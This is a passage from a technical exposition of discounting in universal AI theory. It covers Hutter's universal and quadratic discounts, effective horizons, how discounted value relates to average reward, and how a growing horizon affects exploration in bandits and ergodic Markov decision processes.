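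The half-weight horizon eventually outgrows every computable function. The proof relies on a result about Ω, the probability that a program written by coin flips eventually halts. Gregory Chaitin proved that the shortest program for the first n bits of Ω is longer than n bits, by an excess that grows without limit as n increases. Suppose there were arbitrarily late steps k whose weight made up at least some fixed share of the remaining weight Γ_k. By dominance, the programs that halt after k steps or more have a total probability of at most a constant times Γ_k. At those steps, this probability would be at most a constant times 2^(-K(k)), so running every program for k steps would determine Ω to about K(k) binary digits. Since k has a program of K(k) bits, the first K(k) bits of Ω would then have a program only a constant number of bits longer than K(k), which contradicts Chaitin's result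 once k is large.

So any single step's share of the remaining weight tends to zero. The combined share of the steps from k up to f(k) also tends to zero, because dominance keeps their total weight below a constant times the weight of one suitably chosen later step. So from some age onwards, more than half of the remaining weight lies beyond f(k). An agent with this discount will eventually look further ahead than one with any geometric, power or near-harmonic discount, but the proof doesn't establish at what age this happens.

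### Capping the rewards

In 2003, Hutter said he preferred the universal discount because it allows the agent to mimic more short-sighted ones. A designer who wants the behaviour of an agent with some other discount γ_k can keep the universal agent and cap its discounted reward at step k at c · γ_k, where c is the constant from the dominance inequality. The universal agent can always receive this much, because the cap never exceeds 2^(-K(k)). If the discounted rewards are c · γ_k times the rewards of the original task, the agent maximizes the same sum as the short-sighted agent, multiplied by c.

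If rewards are bounded, a designer can't rescale them to make a geometric discount act like the universal one. At step 10,000, a geometric discount with γ = 0.99 has a weight of about 2^(-145). Even if the shortest program for the number 10,000 took 45 bits, giving that step a universal weight of 2^(-45), the designer would have to multiply its reward by about 2^100 to make up the difference.

If the agent itself applies the discount, the designer must multiply the original reward at step k by c · γ_k · 2^(K(k)) to cancel the agent's weight of 2^(-K(k)). No computer can calculate that factor, because none can calculate K(k), so the environment is in general not one of the computable environments that AIXI considers. The argument works better if the agent simply adds up its rewards and the universal discount is instead an upper limit on them, with the environment keeping the reward at step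 k below 2^(-K(k)). The environment can then give c · γ_k times the original reward, which is computable whenever γ_k and the original rewards are.

Shane Legg and Hutter took this idea further in their 2007 definition of machine intelligence, which drops the discount and admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The rate at which each environment's rewards fade then determines its time preference. Lattimore and Hutter criticized this definition for leaving out an environment that gives the same reward forever.

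For every computable discount whose weights γ_k add up to at most 1, there is an admissible version of the excluded environment with the same task but γ_k times the original reward at step k. An agent that weights environments by simplicity averages over all of these at the start. One of the discounts puts all its weight on step k, and describing it takes only a constant number of bits more than K(k). The average weight on step k is therefore 2^(-K(k)) again, up to a constant factor. As rewards arrive, this agent can observe how fast they are fading and adjust how far ahead it plans, whereas an agent with a built-in discount keeps the same weights throughout.

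### Incomputable weights and favoured steps

AIXI is incomputable whatever its discount, so it matters little that K is incomputable too. A program that approximates AIXI, however, has to replace K(k) with something computable. An obvious candidate is the code length log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, which turns the universal discount into the near-harmonic one. The horizon is then about k², which is long but far from outgrowing every computable function.

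The weights are also not monotone. The number 2^1000 has a short program, while most numbers of similar size have no program much shorter than their roughly 1,000 binary digits. Even if the program for 2^1000 took 100 bits, that step would have about 2^900 times the weight of a typical step of similar size. The steps immediately before and after it also have large weights, because adding or subtracting 1 takes only a few more bits. Given a choice between a reward at a typical step shortly before 2^1000 and the same reward at step 2^1000, the agent would wait, which an agent whose weights never increase would have no reason to do.

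The motivation for a far-sighted agent doesn't require favouring these steps, and which steps are favoured also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every weight by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to reorder any finite set of steps. For example, a contrived language could make step 999,983 the most important of the agent's first million.

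Hutter's 2006 theorems comparing discounted with average reward don't cover the universal discount, because they require weights that never increase and its weights are not monotone. Several results about learning use the condition that γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1. The universal discount, 2^(-K(k)), doesn't satisfy this condition either, although the lecture slides list it as an example. Its ratio is 2^(K(k) − K(k+1)), which is always an exact power of two, so it could converge to 1 only if K(k) eventually stopped changing, and K(k) is unbounded. The same slide also wrongly gives the universal discount a horizon of the order of the agent's age, which contradicts the correct table three slides later.

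### When does the clock start?

Any discount based on age depends on which step counts as the first. If an engineer trains an agent for a million steps and then deploys it, a quadratic discount gives it a horizon of a million steps at deployment. If the engineer resets the step counter at that point, the horizon is one step, although the agent's knowledge and task are the same. The engineer can start the counter at some higher number k₀, but then k₀ is a time-scale chosen in advance, which the power discounts were supposed to avoid. Under the universal discount, a shift by k₀ changes every weight by at most a constant factor, because K(k + k₀) is at most K(k) + K(k₀) plus a constant. Results that hold up to constant factors therefore survive the shift, but the bound does little to limit its effect on the agent's first steps.

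A short early horizon is dangerous in an environment with traps. At step 1, the quadratic discount puts half its weight on the next reward. The agent therefore values a reward of 1 followed by zeros forever at 0.5, and a reward of 0 followed by 0.9 at every later step at 0.45. It takes the first option and has no rewards left to collect by the time its horizon has grown. A geometric agent with γ = 0.99 values the two options at 0.01 and 0.89, so it takes the second.

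Late in its life, the agent may instead be more patient than its users want. Hutter points out in his 2003 paper that users often don't want good output delayed for a marginal gain. At age 100, an agent with quadratic discounting would wait 10,000 steps for a single reward only if the wait made the reward about 10,000 times larger. At age one million, it would wait just as long for an increase of just over 2%.

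Real systems also get switched off. According to the same paper, when the lifetime m is known, the correct choice is equal weights up to step m. If a quadratic agent's operators shut it down without warning after step 1,000,000, then from step 500,001 onwards more than half of its remaining weight is on rewards it will never receive. At step 900,000 the share is 90%. A horizon that grows with age suits the agents described in the theory, which have no foreseeable end date, but people rarely run machines that way.

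### Hutter's changing recommendations

Hutter has not held to one choice of discount. In the 2003 paper he favours the universal discount but is unsure how much the choice matters. He says it may matter little as long as the horizon is long enough and simple to describe, and suggests a fixed last step of 2^(2^16), a number with 19,729 digits. He also says the horizon may turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

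By 2006 Hutter was recommending the quadratic discount, 1/k². His reasons in that year's paper were that it needs no artificial time-scale and makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age, and that power discounts mark the boundary in the paper's theorems on average reward. The paper's table of horizons does not include the universal discount. In his undated lecture slides, Hutter presents both proposals without choosing between them. He credits power discounts with a natural and plausible horizon, and the universal discount with the largest possible horizon and the ability to mimic the others.

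In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter still wanted agents to be free to use a growing horizon, but their paper now used the quadratic discount as the example under which even a weak form of asymptotic optimality is impossible. Hutter wrote the 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, and Catt adapted the opening chapter of a draft of it for the 2022 thesis. That chapter defines value for an arbitrary discount γ_k, normalized by Γ_k, and defines AIXI without fixing the discount.

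## Do discounted reward and long-run average reward agree?

Average reward is the main alternative to discounting for an agent that never stops, and it requires no choice of discount. Write U_m for the running average up to step m:

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m)/m

If U_m converges as m grows, its limit is the agent's long-run average reward. In 2006 Hutter asked when the discounted value V_k converges to the same number as the agent ages. It is not obvious that it ever should, because at step k the average U_(k−1) covers only past rewards, while V_k covers only present and future ones.

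Hutter's paper assumes bounded rewards and a summable discount whose weights are positive and never increase. The agent and the environment are deterministic, so the rewards form one fixed sequence, which may follow any pattern. Under these assumptions, if U_m and V_k both converge, their limits are equal.

The relationship between average reward and discounted value depends on how fast the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, grows relative to the agent's age. If it grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. Power discounts meet both conditions, so either both quantities converge or neither does.

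The exact conditions use the ratio of age to quasi-horizon, kγ_k/Γ_k. The first implication requires this ratio to stay below some constant, and the second requires the same of its reciprocal. The ratio is k/(k+1) for the quadratic discount and about a for the power discount k^(-1-a). It grows without limit for a geometric discount, where it is (1 − γ)k, and tends to zero for the near-harmonic discount, where it is about 1/ln k.

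For geometric discounts, the equality of limits is nearly trivial. The recursion from the first section gives V_k = (1 − γ)r_k + γV_(k+1), so V_k can converge to α only if the rewards r_k also converge to α. The average reward then has the same limit.

Hutter adds that the theorems extend to environments involving chance. Suppose each reward is 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The average reward converges to 1/2 with probability 1, so under a quadratic discount the discounted sum of the rewards that actually occur also converges to 1/2. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, that sum never converges, because runs of 59 heads and runs of 59 tails, though rare, keep occurring and push it above 0.95 and below 0.05.

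### Three reward sequences

The table shows the long-run behaviour of the average and of four discounted values for three sequences of zeros and ones, all used in Hutter's paper. The second and third sequences alternate blocks of ones with blocks of zeros, starting with a single one, and the table gives the block lengths.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | e^(-√k)/√k | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
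|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

For the alternating rewards, the geometric value is 1/(1 + γ) at every odd step and γ/(1 + γ) at every even step. With γ = 0.95, these are 0.513 and 0.487. The present reward has 5% of the weight at every age, so the value alternates between these two numbers forever. Under the quadratic discount, the present reward's share of the weight shrinks as the agent ages. The value is 0.693 at step 1, 0.386 at step 2 and 0.5025 at step 99.

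When rewards alternate between blocks of ones and blocks of zeros, and each block is one step longer than the last, a block that starts at age k is about 1.4√k steps long. This is a shrinking fraction of the agent's age, so the average reward converges to 1/2. At step 4,852 a block of 99 ones begins. The average reward up to then is 0.495. The quadratic agent's value is close to that, at 0.505, because half its weight is on the next 4,852 steps, which span dozens of blocks. The geometric agent has more than 99% of its weight on the 99 ones, so its value is above 0.99. When the zeros begin at step 4,951, its value falls below 0.01.

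A growing horizon is not always enough to make discounted and average reward agree. With the discount e^(-√k)/√k, the half-weight horizon is also about 1.4√k steps, so each block takes up about half of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. The discounted value therefore keeps swinging between 0.33 and 0.67.

In the third sequence, each block is about as long as the agent's whole life before it. The average rises to 2/3 by the end of each block of ones and falls to 1/3 by the end of each block of zeros. The quadratic value has the same range but the opposite timing, so when a block of ones begins, the average is at its low of 1/3 and the quadratic value is at its high of 2/3. Values under other power discounts also fail to converge here, though they may vary only slightly. For k^(-1.1), the value ranges from about 0.483 to 0.517.

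The near-harmonic value converges to 1/2 because its horizon of about k² spans more and more blocks, even though each block is twice as long as the last. But it converges slowly, and is still 0.525 at step 1,024 and 0.512 at step 1,048,576, both of which begin a block of ones. It does not stay within 0.01 of 1/2 until about step 17 million.

An older theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, which *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) uses, also relates averages to geometric discounting, but it keeps the agent at step 1 while γ rises towards 1. In that limit, the geometric value of a bounded reward sequence converges if and only if the average does, and to the same number. For the blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, the value at step 1 is already 0.506 with γ = 0.95, and it approaches 1/2 as γ rises. Hutter's theorems keep the discount fixed and let the agent age, so the geometric value of the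 same sequence can oscillate between 0 and 1.

### Writing the discounted value in terms of averages

Hutter's proof of the first implication rewrites V_k using running averages in place of individual rewards. The weight at any step equals the sum of all later drops in the weights:

γ_i = (γ_i − γ_(i+1)) + (γ_(i+1) − γ_(i+2)) + …

The discount is therefore a stack of flat layers. Layer j gives the same weight, γ_j − γ_(j+1), to every step up to j and none to later steps. From step k onwards, layer j multiplies this weight by the total r_k + … + r_j, which equals j·U_j − (k−1)·U_(k−1). Adding up the layers gives

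V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(j≥k) (γ_j − γ_(j+1)) · [j·U_j − (k−1)·U_(k−1)]

So V_k is a weighted sum of the averages at step k and later, minus (k−1)γ_k/Γ_k times the average at step k−1. The coefficients on the averages at step k and later sum to 1 + (k−1)γ_k/Γ_k, so all the coefficients together sum to 1.

Now suppose that every average from step k−1 onwards lies within ε of a number α. In the worst case the later averages are all too high and the earlier one is too low, or the reverse, and the errors add up. Hence

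|V_k − α| ≤ (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k) · ε

If the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k stays below a constant, the right-hand side tends to zero as the averages converge, which proves the implication.

For the quadratic discount, the factor in front of ε is always below 3. At age 1,000, V_k is 1.998 times a weighted average of the later running averages, minus 0.998 times U_999. If the running averages are within 0.01 of their limit, the value is within 0.03 of it. For a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, V_k at the same age is about 51 times a weighted average of the later running averages, minus about 50 times U_999. The factor is about 101, so running averages within 0.01 of the limit guarantee only that the value is within about 1.01 of it, which is already certain because both lie between 0 and 1.

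The converse proof works the other way round and writes the average as a mixture of discounted values. For the quadratic discount the formula is short:

U_m = 2 · (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_m)/m − V_(m+1)

If V_k converges to α, so does the mean of its first m values, and U_m therefore converges to 2α − α = α. For other discounts, the coefficient on V_(m+1) is Γ_(m+1)/(mγ_m), which is roughly the quasi-horizon divided by age. Under the near-harmonic discount, this coefficient is about ln m, so it is about 14 at step one million and keeps growing. Small fluctuations in the discounted value can then accompany large ones in the average, as in the third sequence.

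These two results don't cover Hutter's discount with an alternating quasi-horizon, from the second section, which meets neither condition. But if the average and the value both converge, their limits are still equal. At infinitely many ages the quasi-horizon is longer than the agent's age, so the factor in the bound is at most 3. At those ages V_k approaches the limit of the average, and since V_k converges, that must be its limit too. Hutter found this proof surprisingly complicated for such a simple statement and suspected that a simpler one might exist.

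### Can the horizon conditions be weakened?

Hutter also proved that if a discount's weights never increase and either condition fails, the corresponding implication is false for some reward sequence.

If the quasi-horizon does not grow at least in proportion to the agent's age, the construction uses blocks of rewards of 1 that are short compared with that age but take up half of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.95, a block of 14 steps is long enough. If such blocks start at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and all other rewards are 0, the average reward tends to 0, but V_k is above 0.51 at the start of every block and close to 0 just after it.

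If the quasi-horizon grows faster than any multiple of the agent's age, the blocks are instead long compared with that age, and their share of the weight tends to 0. Under the near-harmonic discount, blocks of ones can start near steps e^(n²), which are about 3, 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million for the first four blocks, and each can last until the agent's age has doubled. The average is at least 1/2 at the end of every block and falls almost to 0 before the next. The blocks' share of the remaining weight shrinks roughly like 1/n², so V_k tends to 0.

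For many reward sequences, a discount can give the right limit even though its horizon grows more slowly than age. One example is the discount e^(-√k)/√k with alternating rewards, whose average over any N consecutive steps is within 1/(2N) of 1/2. In a proposition for such cases, Hutter states that V_k converges if the averages over windows starting at step k converge and the weights hardly change within each window.

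*General limit value in Dynamic Programming* (2013) has a related result for uncontrolled processes. If the averages converge uniformly over all starting states, so do all weighted averages whose weights have a small total variation (the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights). For a discount that never increases, the total variation of the normalized weights at age k is γ_k/Γ_k, the reciprocal of the quasi-horizon. Any quasi-horizon that grows without limit is therefore long enough under uniform convergence. The paper left open whether the same holds for the best value a decision-maker can achieve.

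### Discounts whose weights sometimes rise

The proofs require that the weights γ_j never increase, because layer j has a negative weight if γ_(j+1) is larger than γ_j. The coefficients in the mixture then still sum to 1, but large positive and negative ones may cancel, so the bound no longer follows.

Hutter's simplest counterexample gives reward 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, under a discount whose weight is zero at every odd step. The average reward tends to 1/2, while the discounted value is 0 at every age. The limits can also differ when no weight is zero. Hutter shows this with a smoother discount, [2 + cos(π√(2k))]/k², for which the ratio of neighbouring weights tends to 1. The rewards alternate between ones and zeros in blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps, and the bracketed factor oscillates in time with them, low during the ones and high during the zeros. The average again tends to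 1/2. Hutter gives the limit of the discounted value as 1/2 − 1/π, about 0.18, but this appears to be a slip. The bracketed factor averages 2 − 2/π over the ones and 2 + 2/π over the zeros, so the limit is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34. Both values differ from the average of 1/2, so the counterexample holds either way.

The theorems do not cover the universal discount either, because its weights are not monotone. Although its horizon grows faster than linearly, convergence of the average does not imply that the discounted value converges to the same limit. For example, let the reward be 1 at the powers of two and 0 at all other steps. Only 20 of the first million steps have a nonzero reward, and the average tends to 0. As in the previous section's argument about this discount's horizon, the weight at step 2^i is at least 2^(-c) times the weight at step i, for some fixed number c, so the powers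 of two beyond step k carry at least 2^(-c) of the remaining weight Γ_k. The discounted value therefore never falls below 2^(-c), which may be tiny but does not shrink as the agent ages.

### Equal values, different policies

Hutter's theorems compare two ways of valuing the same reward sequence, so they do not imply that an agent maximizing discounted reward chooses the same policy as one maximizing average reward. For example, in the trap from the previous section, the average and the discounted value converge to the same limit for each option, namely 0 for the option that pays 1 immediately and 0.9 for the other. An agent with quadratic discounting still takes the immediate 1, because at step 1 it maximizes V_1. The theorems concern only the limit of V_k, long after the agent has made this choice.

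*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes the same problem in terms of regret, how far an agent's total reward over m steps falls short of the best achievable total. In an environment that doesn't allow recovery from mistakes, even the optimal discounted policy can have regret proportional to m. If the environment allows recovery and the discount meets certain conditions, the regret grows more slowly than m, so the loss per step tends to zero.

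A fixed geometric discount can lead to the wrong policy even without traps. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. If either choice returns the agent to the same decision after five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step and the 2 on the last, the average reward per step is 0.2 for the first choice and 0.4 for the second. A geometric agent makes the second choice only if 2γ^4 is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above 0.841. With γ = 0.8, it takes the smaller reward every time. An agent with quadratic discounting takes the smaller reward at steps 1 and 6 and the larger one from step 11 onwards, so its long-run average is the best possible.

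Discounted and average reward are closely linked, despite the geometric agent's mistake. Naik and colleagues point out that averaging the normalized discounted values of the states an agent visits, weighted by how often each state occurs, gives the average reward for any γ. In the alternating sequence, for example, the mean of 0.487 and 0.513 is 1/2. Maximizing this weighted average would therefore maximize average reward. Common learning algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ changes which policy they favour. The paper concludes that average reward is the better objective for tasks without an end.

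Average reward has its own weakness because it ignores any finite stretch of time. Hutter (2003) notes that in simple environments an agent can follow any policy for its first k steps, even if k is a million, then switch to an optimal one and still have the best possible average. Discounted value is stricter because it gives every step some weight when the agent reaches it.

For finite Markov decision processes, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a policy as Blackwell-optimal if it maximizes discounted reward for all values of γ sufficiently close to 1. Every such policy also maximizes average reward, but the converse does not always hold.

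How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the environment. In the example with two rewards, the threshold is 0.841, but it would be 0.9993 if the larger reward came 1,000 steps after the smaller one and both choices again took equally long. Naik and colleagues stress that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance. An agent with quadratic discounting that knows its environment has no such threshold to meet, because it starts taking the larger reward once its age is about 2.4 times the delay, however long the delay is.

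## When does a growing horizon help an agent learn?

Exploring is worthwhile only if the later gains from what the agent learns outweigh the immediate loss. If the present step's share of the remaining discount weight shrinks as the agent ages, the immediate loss from an experiment counts for less.

Suppose an agent faces a two-armed bandit problem, in which it chooses at every step between two slot machines, called arms. The safe arm always pays 1/2. The risky arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability p to its paying 1. One pull of the risky arm reveals which. The agent then stays with the risky arm if it pays 1 and goes back to the safe arm if it pays 0.

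Let w = γ_k/Γ_k be the present reward's share of the remaining weight at age k. Staying with the safe arm forever is worth 1/2. Trying the risky arm now is worth

p + (1 − p) · (1 − w)/2

because a bad arm pays nothing at this step and the agent then earns 1/2 on the other 1 − w of the weight. The two options are equally good when

p = w/(1 + w)

Under geometric discounting, w is 1 − γ at every age, so the break-even belief is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), or about 0.048 at γ = 0.95. An agent with γ = 0.95 and p = 0.04 does not try the risky arm at step 1. Pulling the safe arm gives it no new information, so it faces the same calculation at every later step and never tries the risky arm. If the risky arm is good, the agent earns half of what it could. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the break-even belief to about 0.001, but for any fixed γ, some beliefs are too small to justify a trial.

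Under quadratic discounting, w is 1/(k+1) and the break-even belief is 1/(k+2). The break-even belief falls towards zero as the agent ages, so any belief p above zero eventually justifies a trial.

### Why the agent may wait

A trial that breaks even may still be worth postponing. Seen from step 1, a trial at age k adds

[p(k + 2) − 1] / (2k(k + 1))

to the quadratic agent's weighted sum of rewards. For p = 0.05 this is zero at age 18 and largest at ages 36 and 37, which tie. In general the best age is 2/p − 4, twice the break-even age, or the step after it. The agent does not postpone the trial forever, because the gain shrinks towards zero at late ages and the largest gain therefore comes at some finite age.

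| Belief p | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Quadratic: breaks even | Quadratic: best age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | tries at step 1 | tries at step 1 | 8 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.05 | tries at step 1 | tries at step 1 | 18 | 36 or 37 |
| 0.01 | never tries | tries at step 1 | 98 | 196 or 197 |
| 0.001 | never tries | never tries | 998 | 1,996 or 1,997 |

An agent with geometric discounting either tries the risky arm at step 1 or never does, since waiting multiplies any gain by γ. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) proved a general version of this for discounts they call regular, where the fraction of the remaining weight left after one more step, Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k, never rises with age. Under a regular discount, an agent that has pulled an arm with known odds should keep pulling it. For a geometric discount, the fraction is always γ. For the quadratic discount,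 it is k/(k+1), which rises with age, so the agent may have good reason to leave the safe arm later.

### Settling on the worse arm

Even an agent that experiments can stop too soon when arms are noisy. Suppose the risky arm now pays 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over that probability. With γ = 0.95, the agent tries the arm, tries it again after a 0, and gives it up for good if the second pull also pays 0. By then the arm's expected payoff has fallen to 1/4, and what the agent could still learn is not worth the reward it would give up. An arm that pays 90% of the time starts with two zeros in one run out of a hundred. In those runs the agent earns 1/2 per step forever when it could have averaged 0.9.

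An agent with quadratic discounting may also abandon a good arm after bad luck. But its belief about that arm stays the same while it pulls the safe one, and another trial risks a smaller and smaller share of its discounted future reward, so it returns to the good arm.

Economists and statisticians have known about this defect of geometric discounting for decades. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop choosing among a finite set of prices may never learn which one is best, even if it follows the optimal policy. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes a 1992 result by Banks and Sundaram that whenever the optimal geometric policy selects an arm, it has a positive probability of selecting that arm forever. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that a discounting agent's beliefs converge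 under general conditions, though not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is still optimal in some problems, but not in all.

Gutin and Farias state in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (2016) that for every discount factor γ below 1, there is a two-armed bandit in which the optimal policy under geometric discounting with that γ has regret proportional to the number of steps T.

These results concern agents like AIXI, which explore only when exploring raises their own expected discounted reward. A growing horizon matters for these agents because they have no separate rule that makes them explore. If a designer required an agent to try the risky arm once at step 1, the agent would learn the truth in the bandit with fixed payoffs under any discount.

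### When the Bayesian agent succeeds

In 2002 Hutter gave a condition under which a Bayesian agent needs no exploration rule. The agent assigns a positive prior weight to every environment in a finite or countable class that contains the true one. Like AIXI, it then follows the optimal policy for the resulting mixture. Hutter proved that this policy is self-optimizing whenever self-optimizing policies exist for the class.

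The theorem assumes only that there is a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, π_3, …, one for each age, such that the value of π_k at age k approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class. Each policy need not continue the plan of the one before, so the sequence may not describe an agent that anyone would build. The Bayesian agent still matches the sequence's performance in the limit, and does so with a single consistent policy.

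The proof compares how far the two fall short. In environment ν, let gap_ν(π) be the difference at age k between the optimal value and the value of policy π, and let w_k(ν) be the weight that the Bayesian agent gives to ν at that age. For the true environment μ,

w_k(μ) · gap_μ(Bayes) ≤ Σ_ν w_k(ν) · gap_ν(Bayes) ≤ Σ_ν w_k(ν) · gap_ν(π_k)

The first inequality holds because the sum includes the term on the left and no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayesian agent maximizes average value under these weights, which is the same as minimizing the average gap. Dividing by w_k(μ) bounds the agent's gap in the true environment. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption.

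The bound would be useless if w_k(μ) also tended to zero. Hutter rules this out using the ratio of the true environment's prior weight to its current weight. The ratio starts at 1, and its expected value never increases when μ generates the observations. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the true environment's weight cannot tend to zero. The same property also implies that the weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its starting value.

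The sequence has to work whatever the earlier actions were, because it is hard to say in advance what the Bayesian agent will have done by age k. In the bandit with fixed payoffs, suppose the agent has reached age k without trying the risky arm. A policy that tries it now falls short by w/2 if the arm is bad, and a policy that never tries it falls short by 1/2 if the arm is good. With γ = 0.95, w/2 is 0.025 at every age, so neither shortfall tends to zero and the theorem does not apply. Under the quadratic discount, w/2 is 1/(2(k+1)), which tends to zero. The policy "try the risky arm now if its payoff is still unknown" is then self-optimizing, and by the theorem the Bayesian agent is too, for any p above zero.

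### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter then applied the theorem to a much larger class of finite-state Markov decision processes, where the state is the latest observation. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Many authors require this of every policy, which is a much stronger condition. A maze whose corridors can all be walked in both directions is ergodic in Hutter's sense, even though an agent that always turns left might see only part of it. Bandits are a simple special case.

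For any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, self-optimizing policies exist if γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1. The quadratic discount satisfies this condition, but a geometric discount with γ below 1 does not. The Bayesian agent with quadratic discounting is therefore self-optimizing in every such class. Hutter believed this was new even for bandits.

The proof constructs a policy π_k for each age k. The policy ignores everything that happened before step k and takes random actions for the next d steps. It uses the results to estimate the probability of each transition between states, then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. This policy loses value in two ways. The random phase reduces the value by at most that phase's share of the remaining weight, 1 − Γ_(k+d)/Γ_k, and the errors in the estimates reduce it by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d.

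If neighbouring discount weights become nearly equal as the agent ages, the share of the remaining weight that falls on any fixed number of steps tends to zero. The exploration phase can therefore grow slowly with age while its share still tends to zero. For the quadratic discount, the next d steps at age k carry a share of d/(k+d), and a good choice of d is about k^(2/3). At age 1,000 the agent explores for 100 steps, which carry 9% of the remaining weight. At age one million it explores for 10,000 steps, which carry 1%, and its estimates are ten times as accurate. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95, 100 steps of exploration carry 99.4% of the remaining weight at every age.

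At one point in the proof, the paper says the horizon grows because γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to infinity. "Infinity" is a misprint for 1, the limit used in the theorem and the rest of the proof. A discount whose ratio tended to infinity would not be summable.

Leike's condition is that the ε-effective horizon grows without limit for every ε. Equivalently, any fixed number of steps must take up a vanishing share of the remaining weight, which is all the proof needs. The condition holds for some discounts whose ratio does not converge to 1, such as Hutter's universal discount, because each single step's share of its remaining weight tends to zero, as shown earlier. It also holds for e^(-√k)/√k, whose horizon grows only like the square root of age, so in this class of environments the horizon need not grow in proportion to the agent's age.

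The theorem gives no time by which the agent's behaviour becomes good. Consider a row of ten states and two buttons, where the correct button moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent that presses buttons at random needs 1,022 steps on average to reach the end. At age 1,000, the next 1,022 steps carry slightly more than half of the remaining weight under the quadratic discount. With 21 states, the average is about 2.1 million steps. A Bayesian agent may explore far more cleverly, but the proof guarantees only that it eventually does as well as the random explorer.

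*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) extends the result to environments whose next observation depends on the last n observations and actions, not just the latest. Treating each such sequence as a single state turns the environment into an ordinary Markov decision process, although the number of states grows exponentially with n. The restriction to countable classes is less serious, because the class can include every ergodic process with rational transition probabilities, and these approximate all the others arbitrarily closely. Hutter adds that most of the results hold in some form for continuous families.

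### What does ergodicity contribute?

The proof uses ergodicity to ensure that no mistake is permanent. Whatever state the Bayesian agent has reached by age k, π_k can reach every other state from there, so ignoring the past does no harm. In an environment with a trap, the agent might have lost access to the best rewards before π_k began.

The class also limits how long learning takes. A finite process has a finite, fixed set of transition probabilities, and learning them to a given accuracy takes as long at age one million as at age 100. A growing horizon therefore eventually becomes long compared with the learning time. If the learning time could grow with the agent's age, a longer horizon might not help.

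Hutter stated in 2006 that the real world is neither ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible, nor completely observable. The proof relies on both properties, but the class of all computable environments has neither, and a growing horizon can do harm there.

### Letting γ tend to 1

Learning theorists more often study patience through a sequence of agents, each with a fixed γ, where γ tends to 1 along the sequence. They call a class of environments learnable if, for some such sequence, the agents' value at step 1 approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class. The bandit with fixed payoffs is learnable in this sense. For p = 0.01, every Bayesian agent with γ above about 0.99 tries the risky arm at step 1. It loses nothing if the arm is good and (1 − γ)/2 if the arm is bad, and this loss tends to zero as γ tends to 1. But each agent in the sequence would still refuse to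 try the risky arm if p were small enough.

Learnability measures an agent's value from step 1, so it includes the reward lost while learning, whereas self-optimization measures value from step k onwards and ignores earlier losses. In the bandit with p = 0.05 and a good risky arm, the quadratic agent earns 1/2 per step for 35 steps before it first pulls the risky arm at step 36. Those 35 steps carry 35/36 of its total discount weight, so its value at step 1 is only 0.514 out of a possible 1. A geometric agent with γ = 0.999 pulls the risky arm at once and has a value of 1.

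*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show that learnability also depends on the absence of traps. In one, action a earns 1 at every step and a single use of action b ends all reward for good; in the other, the actions are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both. To address this, Kosoy lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least a fixed probability. For a finite set of Markov decision processes, which may contain traps, the normalized loss then shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of decisions handed over grows like (1 − γ)^(-1/4). Reducing 1 − γ by a factor of 16 thus halves the bound on the loss and doubles the number of requests for help. The policy has to be tuned to γ in advance, so an agent cannot simply become more patient as it runs.

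Hutter warned that the policy to which the agents in the sequence converge can perform very poorly, although it is a natural choice for a single agent. The waiting problem from the first section, with its single payoff of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, is an extreme case. With γ = 0.9999 the agent collects at around step 100. It waits longer as γ approaches 1, and in the limit it waits forever and gets nothing.

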